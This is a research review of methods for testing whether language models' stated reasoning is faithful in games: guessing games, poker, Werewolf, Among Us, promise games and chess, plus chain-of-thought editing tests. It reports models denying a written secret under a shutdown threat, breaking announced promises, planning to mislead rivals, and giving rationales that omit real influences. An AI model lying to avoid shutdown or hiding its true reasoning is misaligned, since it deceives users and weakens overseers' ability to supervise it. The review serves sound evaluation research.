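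Denying every object isn't enough to show deception, because a host with no secret can do the same. GPT-OSS-20B mostly did so in Hangman without any threat, and the rule in *Lying to Win* would label many of those games as deception too. In this game, though, the host writes down its selection and can read it again on later turns, and the case for calling a denial a lie depends on that written selection.

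The deception rate, however, uses only the yes-or-no answers, and Marioriyad and colleagues don't report whether the written selection stayed the same in the branches. Suppose the host wrote "apple" on every turn before the fork. The table shows some things it could do next.

| Selection written in the apple branch | Answer to "apple?" | Answers in the other branches | Counted as deception? | What the host did |
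|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | No | All no | Yes | Denied its written secret |
| Pear | No | All no | Yes | Switched to another secret |
| Apple | No | Yes to pear | No | Denied its written secret and confirmed another object |
| Apple | Yes | Yes to pear | No | Confirmed two objects |
| Apple | Yes | All no | No | Answered consistently |

A host that switches to "pear" breaks the rule that it must keep its selection, possibly to avoid losing. But its answer is true of the object it has just written, so this failure differs from denying a secret it still holds. The measure also doesn't count a host as deceptive if it denies "apple" and confirms "pear". GPT-4o's score of 0% therefore means that it said yes at least once in every game, which is weaker than the "perfect faithfulness" the researchers credit it with.

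The transcripts should be enough to settle this. In the branch that asks about the object the host wrote before the fork, a tester could check which object the host writes and whether it says yes.

### What the shutdown threat shows

The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence than the deception label. Gemini and Qwen never denied every object when the prompt contained only the rules, so they could evidently play the game properly. They often denied every object when the prompt also contained the threat. This is good evidence that the wording caused the denials, and it makes ordinary forgetting unlikely.

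The threat was in the prompt from the first turn, so it may also have affected which object the host selected or whether the host kept to it. Adding the threat only at the fork, after the host had written its selection, would separate these effects.

The results also don't show that the models were trying to avoid being shut down. The researchers didn't test any other strong incentive, such as a large prize or an order to win at all costs, and one of these might have had the same effect. The shutdown prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't define losing, so the models had to infer that answering yes would lose the game.

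A model might also have treated denial as a legal move. The rules require the host to answer yes or no, but they don't explicitly require it to answer truthfully. The game is invalid if the host denies every object on the list, but the player has one turn too few to ask about them all, so the host can deny every object the player names without invalidating the game.

The prompt also doesn't say that the player can't see the host's written selection, so a host that writes "apple" beside the answer "no" may not be hiding anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a similar case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A prompt told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. The researchers think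 it was probably trying to follow the one-letter instruction while refusing to help, since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit the obstruction.

The host's reasoning can be faithful even when its answer is false. Suppose it writes "My object is the apple, but saying yes would get me shut down, so I'll say no." If the threat did lead to the denial, that reasoning is faithful, and anyone who reads it can see why the host lied. If the host instead writes "The player named the wrong object", its reasoning is false and leaves out the influence of the threat. Counting denials doesn't distinguish these hosts, although the second would be much harder to supervise.

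### When to call it a lie

Philosophers traditionally define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that no definition is universally accepted. It also discusses a beggar who has no children but says that all his children need medical attention. If he thinks this statement is neither true nor false, he isn't lying under the traditional definition, though he may be trying to deceive.

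A host with no secret is in a similar position when it says "My word has no A in it". But its claim to have chosen a word is simply false. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* says that ChatGPT Voice made a false statement about its own state, "even if unintentionally", when it claimed to have picked a number. To call that claim a lie, we would also need evidence that the model internally represented that it had not picked one.

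AI researchers often leave out the intention to deceive, because it is so hard to establish. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and require it to hold that belief in the context where it makes the statement. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods" and accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

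- The context contains clear evidence of the fact.
- The model states the fact when a minimal change to the prompt removes the pressure to deny it.
- The model could have done well in training only by learning the fact.

A written secret provides evidence of the first kind. The rules-only prompt in *Lying to Win* nearly provides the second kind, but the host might choose a different object without the threat.

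Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in this work, since researchers already need a way to detect lies to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Games largely avoid this problem when the experimenter writes the secret into the context. Smith and colleagues note that without a written secret, researchers can't tell from two contradictory statements which one the model believed. They also found that when a prompt told Gemini it was Qwen, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, and they interpret this as a changed belief rather than a lie.

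For a guessing game, a tester should require at least the following before calling a false statement about the secret a lie:

1. The secret was in text that the host could read when it made the statement, and the host hadn't replaced it with another.
2. The host reliably answers the same question correctly when it has no incentive to do otherwise.
3. The host favours the false answer, as shown by its probabilities or by repeated branches.
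4. The rules require truthful answers and make clear that the player can't see the secret.

These conditions support the claim that the host knowingly said something false. To show that it meant to mislead the player, the tester also has to vary what the player knows. Shkolnikov did this with a simulated trading agent that had used inside information and was then questioned by its manager. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on how the question was framed. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive framing, but only 8 and 1 with negative framing.

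In a guessing game, the tester could tell the host in some branches that the player has already seen the secret word. If the host denies the word less often in those branches, the chance of misleading the player probably contributed to its denials. The tester should ask both "Is it an apple?" and "Is it something other than an apple?", because otherwise a general tendency to say no could look like an attempt to conceal the word.

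## Hidden cards and hidden roles: from reasoning to decision to action

The host in a guessing game has no reason to mislead the guesser unless the prompt gives it one, as the shutdown threat did. The rules of poker and hidden-role games give players a reason to mislead their rivals. A poker player with a weak hand can win by betting as if it were strong. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out, so a werewolf that admits its role will probably lose. A tester therefore has to score a model's private reasoning separately from what the model says or shows to its rivals.

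A model that bluffs in Kuhn poker isn't necessarily reasoning unfaithfully, because bluffing can increase its expected winnings. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the model holds the jack, the lowest card, and can bet one more chip. Compared with giving up, betting gains the two chips in the pot if the opponent folds and loses the extra chip if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, the average gain is 2f − (1 − f) chips, which is positive when f is above one-third. The opponent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king and won't fold a king, so the bluff gains chips on average if the opponent folds a queen more than two-thirds of the time.

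Suppose the model writes privately, "I have the jack, but they usually fold a queen, so I'll bet", and then bets. The bet misleads the opponent, but the private reasoning describes the card correctly and may well be faithful. A tester would have reason to doubt that the reasoning is faithful if the model bet the jack just as often against opponents it expected never to fold.

Whether a player lies to the others also doesn't show whether its stated reasoning is faithful. A werewolf that falsely says "I'm a villager" may give its real reason in its private notes, like a host that denies its object under threat. A villager can truthfully say that it is a villager and still make up its reason for voting against someone. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) add in *LieCraft* that models may deceive in a game because they recognise it as one, so a bluff is weak evidence of how they would behave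 elsewhere.

### Does the action follow the decision?

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tests separately whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision. The models played Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and up to five shared cards lie face up. A player can fold (give up the hand), check (pass when there is nothing to pay), call (match the current bet) or raise the bet.

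Wang ran 200 hands with each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. In each hand, one model filled all four seats, with a different prompt for each seat. Under one prompt, the model had to think step by step, write its decision on a labelled line such as "DECISION: raise", and then give the action in a format the program could execute.

Wang compared two ways of finding the stated decision. One parser searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the labelled line.

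| Model | Mismatch, free text | Replies the parser could read | Mismatch, labelled line | Replies with a readable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | Under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the parser. A model that weighs several actions mentions them all, and the parser often picked one the model had rejected. Haiku's two rates may come from different prompts, because the 95% matches a separate run in which the model also had to write out a rule. But Flash-Lite wasn't in that run, and its mismatch rate fell almost as much.

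The low rates are only modest evidence of faithfulness. The model writes its action immediately after the labelled decision, so it can make the two agree by copying one word. The reasoning before them might have had no effect on either.

### Does the decision follow from the reasoning?

Wang used a prompt that required the model to write four labelled lines before its action: its equity, the pot odds, a rule and the decision. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot if the hand is played to the end. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. If it costs 10 chips to call into a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with an equity of 0.42 who calls would win back an average of 0.42 × 60, or about 25 chips, for the 10 paid, so calling is better than folding.

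In one hand with those values, Haiku wrote:

- **Equity:** 0.42
- **Pot odds:** 0.167
- **Rule:** fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call
- **Decision:** call

The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku's equity was well above that, so the rule called for a raise. Haiku's explanation was that the hand's marginal strength against several opponents didn't justify one.

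To find such cases, Wang estimated the true equity of each hand from 500 simulations and used a similar rule to calculate a reference action. Wang could analyse 1,928 of the 2,032 decisions Haiku made over 150 hands. Haiku chose the reference action 62.1% of the time. DeepSeek-Reasoner made 2,036 decisions over 200 hands. The table shows how Wang classified the errors in which all the labelled lines were readable.

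| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision doesn't follow from the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and 99.5% of those errors were cautious, meaning that Haiku called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Its stated equity in these errors was rarely close to the threshold for raising and was 0.19 above it on average. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would make errors in both directions.

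That argument depends on how often the rule requires a raise. Raising is the boldest action, so a model that breaks the rule when it requires a raise can only be too cautious. The rule's threshold for raising is very low. When there is nothing to call, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 0.05.

Wang also describes the check as independent of the reference action, because it compares the model's own lines with each other. But the breakdown covers only decisions that differed from the reference, so the table omits any case in which Haiku misapplied the rule but still chose the reference action.

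### Was it the model's rule?

Wang interprets the example as an invalid inference from premises that Haiku had stated correctly. On that reading, Haiku used the rule in its reasoning, but its concerns about the hand overrode the rule.

Alternatively, Haiku may never have used the rule. The prompt dictated the rule line word for word, so Haiku's copy of it is weak evidence of how Haiku decides. Haiku may have based its decision only on whether the hand looked strong enough to raise against several opponents. In that case the rule line is unfaithful, but the remark about marginal strength may be faithful.

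A competent player would have good reason to ignore this rule, because comparing equity with pot odds shows whether calling is better than folding, but not whether raising is better than calling. Another of Wang's results also suggests that models tend not to follow such rules. In the main experiment, one prompt gave the model a similar rule without asking for written reasoning. Haiku chose the reference action 54.6% of the time with that prompt and 53.1% with a prompt that contained no rule. Flash-Lite chose it 49.3% of the time with the rule and 55.9% without it.

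Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about the quality of the hand, and raise whenever the rule required it. Over another 150 hands, with two seats for each version of the prompt, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could apparently apply the rule more often than it had, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for many of the errors. But the result doesn't show whether Haiku had been overriding the rule or playing by a different one, because the instruction would reduce mismatches in either case.

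The logs could help a tester determine whether Haiku misapplied the rule it wrote or followed a different one. The tester could look for another rule, such as raising only above a fixed equity, that predicts Haiku's decisions better than the written rule. If such a rule fits nearly all the decisions, including the supposed misapplications, Haiku was probably following something like it consistently while writing down a different one. The tester could also let the model state its own rule and then check it against the model's decisions in new hands.

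### A gap between knowing and doing

Wang's study refines an earlier claim from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) that models have a "knowing-doing gap", where they reason towards one action and take another. For example, Qwen2.5-3B held a 3 and a 10, reasoned that the hand was weak and folding was best, and then raised.

The researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models and had GPT-4.1-mini score, from 0 to 2, whether the reasoning implied the action taken. In Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, the averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini itself. Qwen2.5-3B scored only 0.18 for getting the facts of the game right, so its main problem was misunderstanding the hand rather than acting against its reasoning.

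Like Wang's free-text parser, the judge had to infer the decision from prose, so some of the gap may be the judge's error. Dai and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on clear examples of good, medium and poor reasoning. They then validated it on 20 professional-style examples produced with GPT-5, and it gave all of them full marks. This shows the judge accepts good reasoning, but gives little evidence of how often it misses a mismatch or reports one that isn't there.

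Their attempt to close the gap shows that a model's words and actions can become more consistent without any evidence that its reasoning is more faithful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 poker decisions and then with reinforcement learning, and its consistency score in Leduc Hold'em rose from 1.68 to 1.90. But a poker-solving program had chosen the action in each of the poker examples, and GPT-5-mini had then written reasoning to match, so the model was learning to imitate explanations that had played no part in choosing the moves. It also still made basic mistakes, in one case recommending a call that the prompt prohibited.

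### Private notes in hidden-role games

Players in hidden-role games also talk, so a tester can compare their private notes with their public claims. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) did this in Werewolf games with eight model players: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who can secretly check one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player. The players reasoned in private scratchpads. After each public statement, the speaker reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it too.

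The self-reports barely distinguished the roles. Werewolves called 76% of their statements deceptive, and villagers, who have much less to hide, called 71% of theirs deceptive. The seer's rate was 74% and the doctor's 69%. The rates were similar partly because the categories included withholding information, and villagers often reported hedging or cautious omissions. The paper's figures also conflict, since its abstract reports that werewolves deceived in only 31% of turns.

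Agarwal and colleagues also used these self-reports to judge how well the other players detected deception. They report that speakers had labelled as deceptive 71–73% of the statements that other players flagged. But speakers had labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so flagging statements at random would have done about as well.

A self-report comes after the statement, so it may itself be an unfaithful explanation. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a player who wins by being voted out, also has speakers label their own statements, with their private notes in view. A tester could do better by checking some claims against the game's log. If a player says "I'm the seer, and I checked Emma last night", the tester can use the log to check both parts. The tester then needs the private notes only to judge whether a false claim or an omission was deliberate.

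Labelling statements by the speaker's role is even cruder. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a study of the similar game Mafia, counts everything the mafia players say as a lie, which would include a remark that it is time to vote.

In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors secretly kill them, and the players meet to discuss whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with Llama 3.2. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation (vague or noncommittal speech) and only 2.2% as false statements. The amount of deception of any type didn't reliably predict who won.

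The players wrote down their thinking before each action. The researchers logged this private text but classified only the public speech. Suppose an impostor says, "I was near Storage, but I didn't really see what happened." Its private text might show that it had just killed someone there and wanted to sound unhelpful, or that it had lost track of events. The classifier would label the statement as equivocation in both cases, and equivocation was the most common label for crewmates too. Before concluding that models prefer ambiguity to lying, one would want to know how often the players wrote privately that they intended to mislead.

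Intentions matter even more when the deception is physical. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a three-dimensional version of Among Us in Minecraft and had impostors write a private line stating the purpose of each movement, task or kill. They used these lines as evidence when labelling 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, such as pretending to do a task or stalking a victim. An impostor wandering among the crewmates could be blending in or just looking for the next room, so a label based on its private line depends on that line being faithful. A tester could check this against what the impostor does next. If it writes that it is following someone until they are alone, it should usually attack once they are.

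Ahn and colleagues found that the most successful impostors relied either on behaving like ordinary crewmates or on making outright false claims. False statements were rare in Llama 3.2's games, but this finding suggests that they aren't rare for models in general.

The tester also has to make sure that the belief being compared with an action is the model's own. In the Werewolf games in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate program estimated each player's role and put the estimates in the model's prompt. The side opposing the werewolves won 39% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without them, yet the models' actions matched the estimates only about a fifth of the time. A model that votes against the program's estimate hasn't contradicted anything it said. It may have had a better reason, or it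 may be a werewolf protecting a teammate. Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish harmful departures from justified and strategic ones, though they leave large-scale classification to future work.

### Private plans and public promises

To find out whether a model planned to mislead, the tester needs its plan from before it spoke. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such plans in *When Agents Lie*, using games where players choose actions for a payoff and have no hidden roles. In groups of five, over ten rounds, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose one.

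In the games where models most often acted against what they had announced, they had already written more than 90% of these breaches into their private plans. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its breaches in that game were in its private plan.

A model can break its announcement without trying to gain at someone else's expense. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill equally, Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcement 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. This left the whole group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive meal.

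The researchers caution that the plan is also generated text and may not reflect the process behind the choice. The format may also have encouraged planned deception by asking each model to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues from the same group, examined this using a resource-gathering game with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. GPT-5.4 players still deceived in 28.65% of messages when their goals were fully aligned, compared with 21.65% when they were competing. This is odd if deception means trying to beat a rival, so the measure may also be counting harmless mismatches.

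A model can also break a promise without mentioning it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a promise written by the experimenters, then let them choose an action. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases on average. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning in 20,428 of these cases, and for most models the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise.

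If a model ignored a promise it hadn't written and chose the action with the best payoff, reasoning that mentions only payoffs may be faithful, though leaving out the promise is easy to mistake for concealment. The omission would be unfaithful if the promise had affected the choice. A tester could check this by changing the promise and keeping everything else the same.

### Hinting at a secret

Some games require a player to reveal part of what it knows. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) bases a test on one such game, The Chameleon. The model sees a category, usually with 12 words, and learns which word is the secret. It then writes a message of up to five words that should show an ally it knows the secret without revealing the word to an opponent, the chameleon. If the secret is "hat", for example, "rabbit" is a good message because magicians pull rabbits out of hats, but the connection isn't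 obvious. Researchers have also used The Chameleon, as they have Kuhn poker, to study beliefs read from activations.

Other language models play the ally and the chameleon. The ally knows the secret and has to pick out the model's message from among five decoys, written without knowledge of the secret. The chameleon sees the message and guesses the word. Let p be the probability that the ally gives to the right message and r the probability that the chameleon gives to the secret. With six messages and 12 words, the scores are

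utility = (p − 1/6) ÷ (1 − 1/6) and leakage = (r − 1/12) ÷ (1 − 1/12),

with negative values counted as zero. The overall score for a message is utility × (1 − leakage). If p is 0.9 and r is 0.3, utility is 0.88, leakage is about 0.24 and the score is about 0.67.

| Message writer | Utility | Leakage | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 91.3% | 33.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 59.2% | 34.9% |
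| Synonym for the category | 31.5% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 69.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 49.9% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3% | 11.9% | 9.5% |

Three of these models scored lower than a message that just gives another name for the category. If utility and leakage were unrelated across messages, GPT-5.4's averages for the two would imply a score of about 32%. Its actual score was 21%, so the messages that helped the ally also tended to give away the secret. The same calculation for humans gives about 60%, very close to their actual score.

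Asking the models to give their reasoning first had different effects on different models. GPT-5.4's utility rose to 84.1%, but its leakage rose to 67.8%, so its overall score barely changed. Gemma's leakage fell to 47.9%, and its overall score rose to 39.2% even though its utility fell. Asking for reasoning changed the models' messages, but Avsian and Heck scored only those messages, so their results don't show whether the content of the reasoning mattered.

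A faithfulness test could ask the model to predict privately which word the chameleon will guess, and compare the prediction with the actual guess. A wrong prediction might be an honest mistake. But if the model repeatedly predicts that a message will reveal the secret and sends it anyway, while writing that it chose the message because it was safe, its explanation is hard to believe. The tester should measure leakage only in the public message. Private reasoning about a good hint often has to mention the secret, and penalising that would reward a model for using the secret without writing it down.

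## Testing whether the stated reasoning changes the move

A guess of 142 can match the reasoning before it even if the model chose that code first and then wrote a deduction to fit it.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a small model to play chess in two ways. When they first taught it to name the best move immediately, reinforcement learning then made it play well but write reasoning inconsistent with its moves. When they first taught it whole sequences of moves, its reasoning matched its moves, and they call this reasoning faithful. The mismatches are good evidence that the first model's moves came from something other than its written reasoning. But the second model could also be choosing its moves directly and be better at writing reasoning that matches them.

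A check for guesses that are right too often has a similar gap. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives the example of an agent that acts at random and states random probabilities. That agent would pass this check even though its stated beliefs have nothing to do with its actions.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham and colleagues introduced four tests that alter the reasoning itself and look for an effect on the answer, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses all of them:

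- Cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer immediately.
- Have another model rewrite one sentence so that it contains a mistake, then let the original model continue from there.
- Have another model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model continue.
- Replace the reasoning with a row of dots.

The first two tests check whether the answer was fixed before the model finished reasoning. Rewording the reasoning checks whether the choice of words carries hidden information, and the dots check whether the model only needed more computation.

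In one algebra problem, the model correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The added mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The table gives results for four of the eight tasks. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the researchers cut the text or added the mistake.

| Task | Score when cut | Score with a mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
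|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

Reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, but changing the reasoning often changed the answer. A tester who picks only games where reasoning improves results could therefore miss games where it affects moves without improving them. Neither rewording the reasoning nor adding dots made much difference to accuracy in this 2023 model, though long rows of dots lowered it slightly on some tasks.

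Using a game in these tests lets the tester predict how altering a deduction should change the model's guess. A program can work out which guesses a player who believed the altered text should make. The tester can then check whether the model's guess changed in the right direction, as well as whether it changed at all.

That is more informative than the scoring in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A model could switch from 142 to a random code because the dots disrupted its output, and its reasoning would still count as faithful.

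Counting changed answers can also miss smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how much the edit lowers the logarithm of the original answer's probability. If an edit lowers the probability of 142 from 0.9 to 0.6, 142 is still the most likely guess, but the score is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41.

### Deleting lookahead in four-in-a-row

The two most detailed tests in board games use four-in-a-row and chess. Both players can see the whole board, so there is no secret and no candidate set, but the methods also work for guessing games.

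In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row. Players take turns putting a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree, which lists the moves the model considered, the replies it expected and its answers to those replies. In a check on 140 traces, three-quarters of the trees exactly matched a human's, and most of the others differed only slightly.

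The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. A full-tree formula worked back from the deepest positions, assuming each player would choose their best move. A "myopic" formula scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic formula predicted the moves better for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the myopic formula 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times.

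A good prediction doesn't prove that the models ignored their lookahead, so Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, because the model could have copied its move from them. They gave the shortened reasoning back to the model, closed it so that the model couldn't add to it, and asked for a move. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

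| Text removed | Discussion of the chosen move | Discussion of another move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole discussion | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, but with paragraphs only about the model's own move put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, but with paragraphs only about the opponent's replies put back too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

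Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The discussion of the chosen move clearly mattered. Removing an equivalent discussion of another move is a good control because it shows that deleting text doesn't by itself disrupt the choice.

The lookahead may still have had an effect. A sentence such as "(1,4) looks strong" mentions only the model's own move, so it could count as shallow even if the model wrote it because of the lookahead. Putting that sentence back would then restore the lookahead's conclusion without the lookahead itself. One could test this by deleting the lookahead where it occurs and having the model rewrite everything after it, as Lanham and colleagues did after adding mistakes.

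Removing the whole discussion of a move also removes most mentions of the chosen square, so the model may change its move only because the remaining text discusses other squares. As a control, the tester could replace the discussion with a sentence that names the move but gives no reason for it. In a guessing game, the tester could delete the deduction that rules out 324 but leave 142 and 324 in the list of codes under consideration.

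### Recovering a chess move from its explanation

Another method is to hide the move and ask a reader to work it out from the explanation. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested this with 200 chess endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move and explained it, and a program removed the move and direct references to it from the explanation. Another model, or GPT-4.1-mini itself, then saw the position and the masked explanation and tried to name the move.

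GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves from the explanations in 38–40% of cases, depending on the style of explanation. It recovered the puzzle's correct solution in only 6–9%, so the explanations fitted the moves it had chosen much better than the correct ones. Given the same explanations, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered GPT-4.1-mini's moves in only 6–10% of cases.

Parfenova ran further controls on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often these two readers recovered the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

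| What the reader saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

When the explanations were unmasked, readers recovered the move mostly by reading it in the text. Masked explanations improved recovery so little that the difference could be due to chance. The controls didn't include GPT-4.1-mini as a reader, so its much higher recovery rate may partly reflect a tendency to choose the same move again when shown the same position.

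Even a high recovery rate would be only indirect evidence of faithfulness. If a model picks a move by habit and then writes a good argument for it, a reader can easily recover the move from the argument. A faithful explanation can also fail the test if the reader is bad at chess, or if the model's real reason was too vague to single out one move. Parfenova therefore treats recovery as a proxy that doesn't reveal the process behind the move.

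In a guessing game, too, when only 142 and 324 are left, a reader with the log can narrow the guess to those two without any explanation. It may predict the guess correctly more than half the time if the model usually picks the lower number. The tester therefore has to measure the reader's accuracy from the log alone instead of assuming a 50% baseline. Masking is also harder, because removing every digit from a deduction about digits leaves little to read.

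In a separate experiment, Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move by its probability, with and without an explanation from another puzzle. Adding the irrelevant explanation made the correct move less likely to rank in the top three. The rate fell from 42% to 26% for brief explanations, from 40% to 22% for step-by-step calculations, and from 36% to 30% for teaching-style explanations.

This shows that unrelated reasoning isn't a neutral replacement, but not how a model uses its own reasoning, because Qwen was reading another model's text. If a tester swaps in reasoning from another game and the guess changes, the original reasoning may have mattered, or the new text may have been distracting. A better test would be to swap in two pieces of reasoning, one that ends with only 142 left and one that ends with only 324 left.

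### Planting a false exclusion

No published study appears to have edited a model's reasoning in Mastermind, Wordle or Twenty Questions to see whether its next guess follows. The closest study is *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which tested agents moving around a simulated grid. Editing the reasoning text strongly changed which actions the models preferred, much more than changing one of their internal representations did. But changes in whether the stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of the models' changes of action.

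The 24-code game from earlier would suit such an experiment. After the guesses 123 and 134, only 142 and 324 are left. The tester cuts off the model's reasoning just before the model works out which codes remain, and makes two copies of the text so far. The tester adds "So there can't be a 1 in the code" to one copy and "So there can't be a 3 in the code" to the other. The model then finishes the reasoning in each copy and guesses.

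A model that believes the first sentence should guess 324, and one that believes the second should guess 142. Suppose the planted sentence determines the guess in a share c of runs, and in the rest the model chooses 324 with probability b. The probability of guessing 324 is then

- c + (1 − c)b when the sentence excludes 1;
- (1 − c)b when the sentence excludes 3.

The difference between the two rates of guessing 324 is c, so any general preference for 324 cancels out. If the model guesses 324 in 85% of runs with the first sentence and 25% with the second, the planted sentence determined the guess in about 60% of runs. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of that estimate is about 6 percentage points. This calculation assumes that both sentences are equally persuasive and that the model always guesses one of the two codes.

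*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses the same kind of minimal edit for opinion questions. It puts either "Yes" or "No" into a conversation as the model's own answer, checks that the two versions differ in exactly one token, and then asks a related question. Matching the versions this closely also avoids a problem Gao and colleagues had with their Werewolf players, where they couldn't tell whether the results came from the content of the added beliefs or from the changed structure of the prompt.

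The planted sentence shouldn't name the guess, because the model could then copy it. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts false reasoning into other tasks, has useful rules for writing such reasoning. The model that writes it must sound confident, must not hint that anything is wrong, and must stop before stating the conclusion.

The log doesn't support either exclusion, but it doesn't contradict them either, since 324 has no 1 and 142 has no 3. The tester can also plant "So there can't be a 4 in the code", which the log does contradict. If the model then guesses a code without a 4, it has followed its written reasoning instead of the log. This is strong evidence that the text affects its guesses, though the guess is bad play. In a game like Lidayan and colleagues', where the model guesses from a written belief alone, the tester could add a letter to the list of excluded letters, but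 the model would have no log to check it against.

### When the model repairs the text

One objection to these tests is that the model didn't write the planted sentence. It may correct the mistake, in which case its guess won't change even if it normally relies on its reasoning.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edits to the reasoning of nine open-weight models, including wrong steps, false facts and unrelated Wikipedia text. The models still reached the right answer in most cases. After one false mathematical claim, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and carried on correctly. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, which probably made recovery easier.

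A test that counts only changed answers would count this model as having ignored the text, even though the model had to use the false claim to reject it. The tester therefore needs to record both the model's guess and what it writes after the edit. The table shows how to interpret some possible results after the sentence that excludes 1.

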